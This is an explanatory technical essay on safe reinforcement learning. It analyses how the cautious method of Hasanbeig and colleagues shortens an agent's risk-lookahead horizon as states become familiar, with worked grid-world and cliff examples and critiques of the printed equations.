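# Looking fewer steps ahead as uncertainty falls: adaptive planning depth in safe reinforcement learning

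## Safe exploration, lookahead and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which is a computer program or a robot controlled by one, by letting it act, observe what happens and collect a numerical reward. Safe exploration is the study of agents that must avoid disasters while they are still learning. In one common approach, the agent predicts the consequences of an action before taking it, which requires choosing how many steps ahead to predict.

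Suppose a robot is crossing a slippery floor with a drop along one edge. On a patch it has hardly visited, it looks several steps ahead before each move, checking, for example, whether going forward and slipping twice could take it over the edge. On a patch it has crossed many times, it looks only one step ahead. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) proposed a rule of this kind, under which the agent looks fewer steps ahead as it visits a state more often.

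### The basic terms

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates these terms with a small version of Pac-Man. The state holds the positions of Pac-Man, a ghost and some food, the actions are the four directions and "continue", and the reward is 100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore how it reached the current state.

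Rewards that lie further off usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward *t* steps away counts at γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 35 now. A value function gives the discounted reward that the agent can expect in the long run from a given state. When it covers a state together with a first action, it is a Q-function:

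$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

Here π is the policy that the agent follows after the first action. Q-learning is a method for estimating the Q-function of the best policy from experience alone. Each time the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and lands in *s′*, it moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

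$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\mu\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate μ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new target. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is −1, the highest estimate available in the next state is 50, γ is 0.9 and μ is 0.5. The new target is −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, and the estimate rises halfway to it, to 27.

The agent doesn't need to know how its environment works to use this update, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But it learns about an action only by taking it, and the proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including dangerous ones such as stepping off a ledge.

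### Safety while the agent is still learning

Much work on exploration avoids this difficulty by making assumptions. Hasanbeig and colleagues pick out two. The first, "soft safety", allows the agent to enter unsafe states despite the consequences. The second, ergodicity, means that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other. If ergodicity holds, the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can reasonably explore by heading for the states it has visited least. This is fine for a video game, but a physical machine may break before the exploration is over.

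Safety of the final policy means that the agent avoids disaster once training has ended. Safety during training means that it also avoids disaster while its policy is still poor and its knowledge patchy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) allow reward to fall short of the best achievable during training, and add up the shortfall over episodes as "regret". They require expected cost, their measure of harm, to stay within a fixed budget in every episode.

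An agent's best score doesn't show how often it broke safety rules during training. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained several agents on the Atari basketball game Double Dunk, with rules against going out of bounds and against shooting before clearing the ball. DreamerV3 reached a best score of 24 and broke the rules 877,499 times in ten million interactions. With a shield, a component that replaces actions it classes as unsafe, the same agent also reached 24 but broke the rules 66,248 times. These are single runs, so the exact ratio of violations deserves little weight.

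Training in a simulator often removes the problem, because simulated crashes cause no harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept this but observe that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have accurate enough simulators. Even an agent pre-trained in a simulator meets uncertainty once it leaves the region it knows to be safe. They also argue that safe exploration is almost impossible for an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment, because it could discover dangerous actions only by trying them. The agent therefore needs some prior model. Even with one, it needs data to learn where it is safe, but may gather data only where it already knows it is safe. Yang and colleagues make use of this circularity by letting better data enlarge the permitted region, which then supplies better data.

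Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate the same process with a novice helicopter pilot, who lifts off slightly, lands at once, and repeats this with gradually longer hovers, always keeping a safe landing within reach. The manoeuvres the pilot will eventually perform would be reckless on the first day. What counts as safe during training therefore depends on how much the learner knows, and a sensible method should relax as knowledge grows. Almost nobody in this literature disputes this, but it is harder to decide what exactly should relax.

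The field also has no settled method for keeping agents safe during both learning and operation. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a longstanding goal that existing approaches struggle to reach. Wendl and colleagues find that methods with safety proofs often fail to scale to complex tasks, while methods that do scale typically fail to keep the agent safe as it learns.

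### Lookahead, and the two jobs it does

To predict the result of an action without taking it, an agent needs a transition model: an estimate of the probability of each next state, given a state and an action. In a small environment the agent can build one by counting. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the area, give the standard formula:

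$$\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}n(s,a,s'')}$$

where *n*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the number of times that action *a* in state *s* has led to *s′*. If the robot has tried "forward" twenty times from one cell, and seventeen of those attempts took it forward, the model puts the chance of success at 0.85.

Such a model predicts one step. Lookahead over several steps feeds each predicted state back into the model to obtain the next, and the horizon, *H*, is the number of steps covered. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot among vats of acid. Looking two steps ahead, the robot avoids the vat beside it but cannot tell that a nearby conveyor belt ends in another vat. Once it steps onto the belt, it is in a dead end, a state that is not itself unsafe but from which the agent can no longer avoid an unsafe one. A longer horizon would have revealed the danger but required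 more computation. An agent with five actions has 3,125 action sequences to consider over five steps, and about 30 billion over fifteen.

An agent can use lookahead to find rewarding actions or to rule out dangerous ones, and the word "horizon" covers both. A planning horizon serves the search for reward. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, study agents that choose the action sequence with the highest predicted total of

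$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}+\gamma^{H}V(s_H)$$

The terms in *r* are the predicted rewards of the *H* simulated steps, each discounted by how many steps ahead it is. The last term applies the agent's value function *V* to the state where the simulation stops, to estimate the rewards after that point. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

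A veto horizon, by contrast, is the number of steps over which the agent, or a shield attached to it, estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state. It refuses the action if that probability is too high. One system may use both horizons, with different lengths. Goodall and Belardinelli train the reward-seeking policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps but check its actions for danger over 30. For each check, the system generates 512 imagined futures and allows the action only if at least 99% look safe. Each simulation runs for only 15 steps, because the model's errors would accumulate if it ran for longer. A learned estimate of future danger, which they call a safety critic, covers the remaining steps.

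Shortening the lookahead has different effects depending on whether it is used to plan for reward or to veto dangerous actions. A robot that plans two steps ahead can still head for a goal fifty steps away if a good value function estimates the reward beyond those two steps. A two-step veto with no estimate of what follows misses any danger beyond the second step. The method of Hasanbeig and colleagues uses lookahead only for the veto. Q-learning estimates the rewards without lookahead, and a separate calculation on the transition model removes actions whose estimated danger is too high.

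### Chance, ignorance and bad values

Some prediction errors come from real chance in the environment, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. On the slippery grid that Hasanbeig and colleagues use as a test, a move succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes the robot to a random cell in its neighbourhood. Practice doesn't change these odds.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the agent's ignorance of the transition probabilities, and more data removes it. After ten attempts at a move that succeeds 85% of the time, the typical error in the estimated success rate is about 11 percentage points. After a thousand attempts it is about 1 point, although the robot still slips just as often. Model uncertainty can exist even when nothing is random. Yang and colleagues use a deterministic environment, in which each action has one definite result, and represent the agent's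 ignorance as a set of states that the action might lead to. Wendl and colleagues represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately in their equations, with random noise in every transition and a set of plausible models consistent with the agent's data. While that set is wide, even a routine action is partly an experiment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that when the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is exploratory and may end in catastrophe.

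Value error, the gap between the agent's value function and the true one, is a separate matter. A robot could have the exact transition probabilities and still have useless Q-values, because it has not yet computed what those probabilities imply for long-term reward.

An agent that plans for reward may need a longer horizon when its value function is inaccurate, but a shorter one when its model is. Looking further ahead replaces value estimates with simulated rewards. Sikchi and colleagues prove that an *H*-step lookahead reduces the contribution of value error to the worst-case loss to at most γ^(H−1) of what it would be if the agent acted greedily on the value function. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, less than 39% of it remains. But each extra step also relies on the model once more. If the model's one-step probabilities are off by up to 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference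 in the probability that two distributions give to any event), its predictions ten steps out can be off by up to 10%. The value function and the model tend to be inaccurate at the same time. Moerland and colleagues point out that methods which plan more when values are uncertain will plan most at the start of training, when a learned model is close to random, and they treat this conflict as an open research question.

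In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built language-model agents that choose a new horizon at every step, which may be zero, based on how the task is going and the stakes of the decision. They avoided a single fixed horizon because short lookahead misses long-term dependencies, while long lookahead amplifies model errors and wastes computation.

Given all this, the rule for the robot near the drop seems backwards. It has the robot look only one step ahead on ground it has crossed hundreds of times, where its model is accurate and could predict many steps ahead with some confidence. On new ground, where the model is little more than a starting assumption, the rule has the robot chain several doubtful predictions together.

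Error in the value function does not clearly justify shortening the horizon as uncertainty falls, either. A veto that ignores everything past its horizon is in effect using a value function for danger that is zero everywhere. The model improves as the agent learns, but this value function does not, so by the reasoning that applies to planning for reward, the horizon should lengthen.

Hasanbeig and colleagues shorten the horizon to make the agent less cautious, not to improve its predictions. Once confidence about a state has grown, they write, "the agent considers riskier decisions by just looking one step ahead". This purpose makes the rule understandable, but it doesn't explain why an agent that has learned to predict further ahead should become bolder by looking less far ahead.

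## How the agent estimates danger several steps ahead

In the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, the agent looks ahead by calculating how likely disaster would be if it made the worst available choice at every later step, rather than by forecasting what will probably happen. For this it needs to know which nearby states are unsafe and where its actions lead. It detects the unsafe states with its sensors and learns where its actions lead by counting their past outcomes.

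### What the agent can see

Hasanbeig and colleagues write the agent's task as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements on sequences of events, such as "eventually reach the target and never enter an unsafe cell". Software converts the formula into a small state machine that tracks progress on the task, and the agent earns reward when the machine reaches a goal stage. A state is unsafe if entering it makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

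The agent has no map of these unsafe states. It sees whether a state is safe only if that state lies within its observation radius, written $r_o$. From state *s* it sees the set

$$O(s)=\{s' : d(s,s')\le r_o\}$$

where *d* is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could get from *s* to *s′*. A pit just behind a long wall can therefore be out of view. The robot in the slippery grid-world has a radius of 2. If each step takes it to one of four neighbouring cells or leaves it in place, it sees at most 13 of the grid's 400 cells. The subset of visible states that are safe is $O_{safe}(s)$.

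The agent assumes its observations are correct, though real sensors make mistakes. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the cautious method, points out that a robot with unreliable sensors could replace the yes-or-no label with a probability that the cell is unsafe.

### Learning the transition model by counting

The robot can see a pit two cells away, but to estimate how likely it is to end up there, it needs its transition model, which it builds in the usual way, by counting transitions. The estimated probability *P_a*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is ψ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the number of times action *a* in state *s* has led to *s′*, divided by Ψ(*s*, *a*), the number of times the agent has taken *a* in *s*.

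Hasanbeig and colleagues use less usual starting values, with every Ψ at 1, partly to avoid dividing by zero, and every ψ at 0. The first time the agent tries an action, Ψ rises to 2. Adding one to ψ for the observed outcome would make the estimate one half, so they set that ψ to 2, which makes the estimate 1. Each later attempt adds one to Ψ and one to the ψ of the observed outcome.

As a result, the first outcome counts twice. Suppose a robot tries a move ten times and slips once. If it slipped on the first attempt, the estimated chance of slipping is 2/11 (about 0.18). If it slipped on a later attempt, the estimate is 1/11 (about 0.09). The difference shrinks with more attempts. With ten slips in a hundred attempts, the estimate is 0.109 if the first attempt was a slip and 0.099 if it wasn't.

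For an action that the agent has never tried, the ratio is 0/1 for every next state, which is not a probability distribution. The algorithm therefore takes an initial transition model as an input. In the initial model for the grid-world, every move succeeds, although the real robot sometimes ends up elsewhere. The formula for updating the estimate has no term for the initial model, so the first observation of an action in a given state replaces the model's prediction for that action and state.

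The agent also keeps separate counts for each state and action. With 400 cells and five actions, the grid-world robot has 2,000 state-action pairs, and finding that one cell is slippery doesn't change its estimates for the next. When it enters an unvisited cell, it has only the initial model to rely on, however much experience it has elsewhere. The counts carry over between stages of the task because they describe how the robot moves, not its goal.

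The ratio is a point estimate with no error bar. After one observed transition, the agent gives the outcome it saw a probability of 1 and every other outcome a probability of 0. If a move goes badly wrong 1% of the time, fifty attempts will include no accident about 60% of the time, and the agent will then estimate the danger as zero. The agent also uses an estimate of 0.9 the same way in its risk calculation whether it comes from ten attempts or ten thousand.

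Hasanbeig and colleagues represent the agent's belief as a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of transition probabilities. The distribution narrows as data accumulate, so its width could provide an error bar for the risk estimate, but the risk calculation uses only the mean. Mitta and colleagues warn that an agent relying on the mean alone may prefer an action with a lower estimated risk even when it has little reason to trust the estimate.

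A Dirichlet prior with larger starting counts also makes the mean change less after each observation. In one set-up, Mitta and colleagues give the intended outcome of a move a starting count of 12 and each of the four alternatives a count of 1, so the agent initially estimates a 75% chance of success. If the agent slips on its first attempt, that estimate falls to 12/17, or about 71%. With Hasanbeig and colleagues' starting counts, the same slip would reduce the estimate to zero.

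### Working backwards from the horizon

With labels and a transition model, the agent can calculate danger by starting at the end of its lookahead and working back. At the horizon, each state *x* gets the value

$$u_H(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in O_{safe}(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent then moves back one step at a time:

$$u_k(x)=\min_{a}\sum_{x'}P_a(x,a,x')\,u_{k+1}(x'),\qquad k=H-1,\dots,0$$

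For each action available in *x*, the agent averages the values of the possible next states, weighting each by its estimated probability. It then keeps the lowest of these averages. It does this only for states it can see are safe. Unsafe states stay at 0, so a path that enters one doesn't count as safe even if it later leaves. After *H* rounds, *u*₀(*x*) is the lowest probability of staying safe for *H* steps from *x*, over all the ways the agent might behave.

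Working backwards keeps the calculation small. For the grid-world robot, with 13 visible cells, five actions and two rounds, it requires at most 130 averages. If the visible area stays the same, another round adds at most 65 more, whereas listing every sequence of actions would multiply the work by five for each extra step. A larger observation radius requires more computation because the number of visible cells grows roughly with the square of the radius.

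The last calculation concerns the action that the agent is actually considering:

$$U_H(s,a)=1-\sum_{s'}P_a(s,a,s')\,u_0(s')$$

*U_H* is the estimated risk of taking action *a* now and then choosing as badly as possible. The agent refuses the action if *U_H* is at or above the critical probability, a threshold fixed before training. The planning depth *H* equals the observation radius when a state is new to the agent, and it shrinks with repeated visits.

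### A worked example beside a cliff

Suppose an agent is on a line of cells numbered by their distance from a cliff, which is at 0. It has three actions. "Toward" always moves it one cell closer to the cliff. "Stay" and "away" work as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise move it one cell closer. The agent knows these probabilities, is in cell 2 and can see three cells in each direction.

With *H* = 2, every visible cell except the cliff starts at 1. In the first backward round, cell 1 drops to 0 because "toward" leads from there over the edge. Cells 2 and 3 stay at 1 because no single step from either can reach the cliff. In the second round, cell 2 drops to 0 because "toward" leads to cell 1, whose value is now 0. Cell 3 stays at 1 because the cliff is three steps away.

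| Cell | At the horizon | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cliff) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent computes *U*₂ by applying the final formula to the last column. When *H* = 1, there is only one round, so the agent applies the formula to the second-to-last column instead.

| Action from cell 2 | *U*₂ | *U*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Away | 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.1 | 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.1 |
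| Stay | 1 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0) = 1 | 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.1 |
| Toward | 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 |

Only the estimated risk of "stay" depends on the horizon. The agent treats staying in cell 2 as certain disaster when *H* = 2 and as a 10% risk when *H* = 1, although the floor and the agent's knowledge of it are the same in both cases.

### Assuming the worst later choices

If the agent chose "stay" in cell 2 and again for the next two steps, the same period that *U*₂ covers, it would fall only if it slipped at least twice in three attempts, which has a probability of 0.028. The figure of 1 is based on the assumption that the agent will instead walk to the edge and step off after its first "stay".

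In this example, *U_H* equals the probability that an action leaves the agent within *H* cells of the cliff. The "toward" action never fails, so an agent making the worst choices moves one cell closer to the cliff with each step, and every cell within *H* steps of the edge has a value of 0. The lookahead therefore acts as a distance buffer *H* cells wide.

Within the buffer, *U_H* is lower when the agent might not reach the danger. If "toward" worked only 80% of the time and otherwise left the agent where it was, *U*₂ for "stay" would fall from 1 to about 0.67. *U_H* then depends on both distance and the estimated probabilities, as it usually does on a slippery floor.

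Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability in the grid-world at 0.82. Such a high limit is easier to understand because the quantity it limits can reach 1 when the agent is merely standing near a drop. It would be reckless as a limit on the chance of an accident. They chose the number for illustration and recommend a more conservative one for an unknown environment.

The pessimism is deliberate, and Hasanbeig (2020) calls the estimate of staying safe "pessimistic and conservative" in his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*. This caution makes sense because the part of the agent that pursues reward chooses the later actions, and early in training those choices may be little better than random. If the transition model is right, *U_H* is an upper limit on the risk whatever that part of the agent does next.

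It also avoids a circularity that Mitta and colleagues point out. The risk of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which in turn depends on its estimates of risk. Fixing the later actions in advance removes this circularity. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume the agent will take the worst actions, while Mitta and colleagues assume it will take those it believes safest.

Because the agent assumes the worst, it counts accidents that its own veto would prevent. To walk off the cliff from cell 2, it would have to choose "toward" in cell 1, where that action has a risk of 1 and the veto would block it. The calculation also can't distinguish a state where an accident is unavoidable from one where the agent merely has a bad option. Cell 1 has a value of 0 even though stepping away works nine times in ten. A conveyor belt that carried the agent over the edge whatever it did would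 also have a value of 0.

The buffer still works despite some errors in the model. Suppose the agent wrongly believed that it never slips. *U*₂ for "stay" would still be 1, because the walk to the cliff doesn't depend on slipping, so the agent would still avoid staying in cell 2. With *H* = 1, the same mistake would give "stay" an estimated risk of 0, which leaves out the 10% chance of sliding to the edge.

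But the agent is pessimistic only about its own choices. It uses the estimated transition probabilities without allowing for the possibility that the true ones are worse. Wendl and colleagues use a set of plausible models to guard against such errors, but the recursion for *u_k* has no equivalent. If the agent had tried "toward" only once at the edge, happened to stay in place, and therefore estimated that the action was harmless there, the calculation would no longer treat it as a route over the cliff.

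Overestimates of danger can be harder to correct than underestimates. Suppose the agent doesn't know the probabilities beside the cliff, and slips the first time it tries "away" from cell 2. Its counts now give a slip probability of 1, so *U*₂ for "away" is 1 − *u*₀(1) = 1. The agent refuses the action from then on, and the estimate never improves because the agent gathers data on an action only by taking it. Shortening the horizon to one does not help, because cell 1 still has a value of 0. The agent would thus lose its best way out of cell 2 after one in ten first attempts.

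Mitta and colleagues saw a related failure in their grid-world. They gave an agent no useful prior knowledge, setting every starting count to 1, and capped acceptable risk at 1%. In a cell from which it could see danger, the agent judged every action too risky and picked "stay" at random. The attempt went well, so "stay" now looked safer than the untried alternatives, and the agent chose it on every later visit, leaving the cell only when it slipped. Their method estimates risk differently, but the cause is the same. The agent can correct its estimates only by taking actions that those estimates rule out.

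### Two oddities in the printed equations

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe *U_H* as the risk over *H* steps, but the formula covers *H* + 1. The value *u*₀ already covers *H* steps from the next state, and the action that leads to that state adds one more. In the cliff example, "toward" takes the agent from cell 2 to cell 1, which is safe, so its risk over a single step is zero. But *U*₁ is 1 because the formula includes a second step, which takes the agent over the edge.

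A clearer measure is the *n*-step risk, the probability of entering an unsafe state within *n* steps, counting the action under consideration as the first. *U_H* is then the (*H* + 1)-step risk under the worst later choices. In this method, an agent that looks "one step ahead" checks its next action and one more after it. The extra step matters because it interacts with how the agent handles states it can't see. Otherwise, it could be treated as a harmless convention in which *H* counts only the steps after the action.

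The starting rule gives the value 1 to states in $O_{safe}(s)$ and 0 to all others, including every state outside the observation radius. The agent therefore treats states it can't see as unsafe. Because $O_{safe}(s)$ depends only on the agent's current position, a state it has already seen to be safe goes back to 0 once it is out of range.

This has no effect when *H* is smaller than the radius, because *H* + 1 steps cannot take the agent beyond what it sees. In a new state, however, *H* equals the radius. Suppose a robot with a radius of 2 stands in the middle of an empty floor and believes that its moves always succeed. After any move, two more steps in the same direction would take it three cells from where it started, to a cell it cannot see from there. The worst-case value of that path is 0, so *U*₂ is 1 and the robot rules out every move. It can still stay where it is, because two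 steps from its current cell cannot take it beyond what it sees.

Read literally, the equations therefore forbid every move in open space, but they still allow the robot to wait. Before leaving each new cell, it would have to wait there until repeated visits had shortened its horizon to one. Hasanbeig and colleagues probably did not intend this.

The same rule changes the result beside the cliff. If the agent in cell 2 has a radius of 2 instead of 3, cell 5 is out of view and starts at 0. After one round back, cell 4 is worth only 0.1, because stepping away from it leads into the unseen cell nine times in ten. After the second round, cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The risk of stepping away from the cliff is then

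$$U_2(2,\text{away})=1-(0.9\times0.19+0.1\times0)=0.829$$

instead of 0.1. "Stay" and "toward" are both at 1, so with a critical probability of 0.82 the agent would refuse all three actions. The printed algorithm has no instruction for this case. Mitta and colleagues do provide one: when no action is safe enough, their agent takes whichever has the lowest estimated risk.

Two small changes would each remove the problem with unseen states. The first is to do one round fewer, using *u*₁ in place of *u*₀ in the final formula. This would correct the step count, since *U_H* would then cover exactly *H* steps, and with *H* equal to the radius the agent would never need to consider a state out of view. But it would narrow the buffer by a cell. In the cliff example, *U*₂ would take the values that *U*₁ has now, and *U*₁ would be 0 for all three actions.

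Alternatively, the agent could keep the extra round and treat unseen states as safe until it learns otherwise. With a radius of 2, this would restore the figure of 0.1 for stepping away from the cliff, but the last step of the lookahead might then reach a dangerous state that the agent had assumed was safe.

Mitta and colleagues avoid both oddities. Their recursion counts a state as dangerous only if it is "observed and unsafe", and their horizon includes the action under consideration. They also keep the horizon within the observation radius, so assuming unseen states are safe never affects the result. Hasanbeig's thesis, by contrast, repeats the original recursion and starting counts.

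## How the horizon shrinks with experience, and how the method performed

The cautious agent keeps a separate planning horizon for each state and shortens it from the observation radius to one step as it revisits that state.

### The two schedules

Hasanbeig and colleagues measure familiarity by *v*(*s*), the number of times the agent has acted in state *s*. The agent gets this number by adding up the counts Ψ(*s*, *a*) over all actions. The horizon is a decreasing function of it:

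$$H(1)=r_o,\qquad \lim_{v\to\infty}H(v)=1$$

A second schedule limits how many actions the agent may choose from. The agent first removes every action whose estimated risk is at or above the critical probability, which leaves the set

$$A_H(s)=\{a : U_H(s,a)<p_{critical}\}$$

It ranks these actions from the lowest risk to the highest and considers only the first κ of them, where κ rises with visits:

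$$\kappa(1)=1,\qquad \lim_{v\to\infty}\kappa(v)=|A_H(s)|$$

The agent can take only the action it believes safest in a new state, but it can take any action that passes the threshold in a very familiar one. The state-action pairs that satisfy both limits make up the safe padding. The padding grows because κ rises and because a shorter horizon usually lowers the estimated risks, which lets more actions pass.

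Neither the paper nor Hasanbeig's thesis gives a formula for *H* or κ, or the visit counts at which they changed in the experiments. Hasanbeig and colleagues add that both *H* and κ can be step functions, so that the agent doesn't need infinitely many visits to reach a horizon of one. *H* has to be a step function, because it is the number of rounds in a calculation and can only be a whole number.

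The table below is an invented schedule that meets the conditions, for an agent with a radius of 4 and five actions.

| Visits to the state | Horizon *H* | Most actions considered (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6–20 | 3 | 2 |
| 21–50 | 2 | 3 |
| 51–100 | 1 | 4 |
| Over 100 | 1 | 5 |

Anyone programming such a schedule would have to correct for the starting counts. Every Ψ starts at 1, so with five actions *v* starts at 5, and the condition for *v* = 1 never applies. If the agent looked up *v* in the table without this correction, it would reduce its horizon after a single visit.

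### Choosing between the remaining actions

While κ is 1, the agent's reward estimates don't affect what it does, which is a drawback even where there is no danger. In the middle of a safe floor, all five actions may have the same estimated risk, and the robot's action then depends on how the program breaks ties.

Once several actions are available, the agent takes the one with the highest value of

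$$Q(s,a)-r_p\,U_H(s,a)$$

Risk therefore affects the choice twice, first through the veto and then through a penalty on the actions that pass it. The weight $r_p$ scales the penalty. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the same symbol for the reward the agent earns when it reaches a goal stage of its task. If the two values are the same, the penalty for an action with an estimated risk of 0.5 is half that reward.

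That is a heavy penalty when the goal is far away. Suppose a robot will earn a single reward of 1 at a target twenty steps away, its moves always succeed, and γ is 0.9. With correct Q-values, a step toward the target is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, and waiting one step is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. If moving has an estimated risk just two percentage points higher than waiting, the robot will wait, and since its situation hasn't changed, it will probably wait again. A penalty of this size could make the agent very timid, even though a critical probability of 0.82 seems lax.

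In the cliff example from the previous section, with a critical probability of 0.82, a horizon of 2 allows only "away". A horizon of 1 also allows "stay", though the agent still won't step toward the cliff. "Stay" and "away" have the same estimated risk of 0.1, so if κ is at least 2, the Q-values decide between them. With a Q-value of 0.4 for "stay", 0.3 for "away" and a penalty weight of 1, the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so the agent stays.

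### One pass through the algorithm

Hasanbeig and colleagues call the Q-learning part of the agent the optimistic learner. Their pessimistic learner maintains the transition model, calculates *U_H* and determines which actions the agent may consider. The two learners work together at each step as follows.

1. The pessimistic learner calculates the risk of every action in the current state *s*, using that state's horizon. It removes the actions at or above the critical probability, ranks the others and keeps the κ safest.
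2. The agent takes whichever of these has the highest Q-value after the risk penalty.
3. The agent sees which state it has reached, adds the transition to its counts and recalculates the probabilities for the action it took.
4. The visit count for *s* has risen by one, so the agent updates *H* and κ for that state. The new values apply the next time it acts there.
5. The optimistic learner receives the reward and updates the Q-value of the action.
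6. The agent continues from the new state. The episode ends if the agent makes its task impossible, for example by entering an unsafe state, or if it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The printed listing never resets the step counter between episodes. An agent that followed it exactly would stop moving for good once its total step count reached the limit, so the omission is presumably an oversight.

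The two learners also interact when Q-learning updates a value, because the update uses the highest Q-value among all actions in the next state, including any that the pessimistic learner would refuse. Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic learner's restrictions don't affect convergence, because Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one.

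That conclusion holds for actions that the agent keeps trying, as the convergence proof requires. If the veto always blocks an action, that action keeps its starting Q-value. This does no harm if the starting values are zero, because rewards in the method are never negative and so a blocked action can't look better than it is. But Hasanbeig and colleagues allow any finite starting values. If an action blocked in some state started at 1, Q-learning with γ = 0.9 would eventually assign a value of at least 0.9 to any action that always leads to that state. The agent would then be drawn toward the state even if it offered no reward.

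### The comparison with a trainee pilot

Hasanbeig and colleagues base the method on how people learn to control things. Their example is the trainee helicopter pilot from the first section, who hovers for a little longer each time. They note that people use their own predictions when deciding what to try, and keep correcting those predictions with what they observe. The cautious agent does both, and the growth of its safe padding resembles the pilot's gradual move to harder manoeuvres.

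The comparison with a trainee pilot supports κ better than it supports *H*. A trainee begins with one or two gentle manoeuvres and adds others with practice, much as κ adds actions. But the pilot in the story never starts looking less far ahead. The pilot always makes sure that a safe landing is possible, and has to keep one possible for longer during a longer hover. An experienced pilot can presumably also foresee the results of a manoeuvre further ahead than a novice can.

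The pilot's safety check also differs from the agent's. The pilot checks whether a safe landing is possible given the best available response, whereas *U_H* assumes the worst one. A pilot who has learned to hover over one part of an airfield can also hover over the rest of it, but the agent starts again as a novice in every new cell.

### Whether visits measure knowledge

Keeping a visit count takes almost no computation. The count is also a sensible long-run guide to what the agent knows, because an agent that kept returning to a state forever and trying every permitted action there would learn the transition probabilities for those actions exactly. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that their schedules fit the assumption of infinite visits that Q-learning already makes. But the horizon shrinks after a finite number of visits, when the count can be a poor measure of the agent's knowledge.

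#### Visits to a state and trials of an action

Hasanbeig and colleagues write at one point that the padding's growth depends on how often the agent has visited a state-action pair, but their schedules use the total number of visits to the state. If a robot has acted fifty times in a cell, the horizon is therefore the same whether it tried each of the five actions ten times or one action fifty times.

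The second case is plausible because κ starts at 1, so on early visits the agent always takes the action it ranks as safest. If that action goes well, its rank is unlikely to fall. The agent then shortens its horizon for all five actions based on experience with only one, while still relying on its initial model for the other four.

Something similar happened when Mitta and colleagues' agent kept choosing "stay" in a cell from which it could see danger. In that run, the agent visited the cell far more often than any other but learned about only one of the five actions there. A schedule based on visits would have treated this cell as the best known on the map.

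Basing the horizon on the count of the least-tried action would not work, because the veto may block an action forever. Beside a ledge, the count for stepping off would stay at zero, and the horizon would never shrink. Giving each action a horizon based on its own count would avoid this. The agent could look one step ahead for a move it had made hundreds of times, and as far as possible for one it had never tried.

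#### Neighbours that the agent has never visited

Even a separate count for each action would cover only the first step of the lookahead. To calculate risk over several steps, the agent also needs transition probabilities for the states it might reach next, and the current state's count gives no information about those. Suppose a robot has passed along a corridor a thousand times without entering the rooms on either side. At a doorway its horizon is 1. It has good estimates of what happens in the corridor, but to calculate the risk of entering a room it also needs transition probabilities inside the room, and those are unchanged from its initial model.

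Work on exploration ran into the same problem. Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, call this locality "a major limitation of counters". An ordinary counter can guide an agent toward actions it has rarely tried, but it measures only what the agent stands to learn from the immediate outcome. It misses what the agent might learn further on. Their replacement, the E-value, starts at 1 for every state and action, and after each step the agent updates it by

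$$E(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,E(s,a)+\alpha\,\gamma_E\,E(s',a')$$

where *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the agent takes there, α is a learning rate and γ_E is a discount factor. This is a way of learning Q-values in a copy of the environment where every reward is zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, and whatever is left of the initial 1 measures how much the agent has still to explore.

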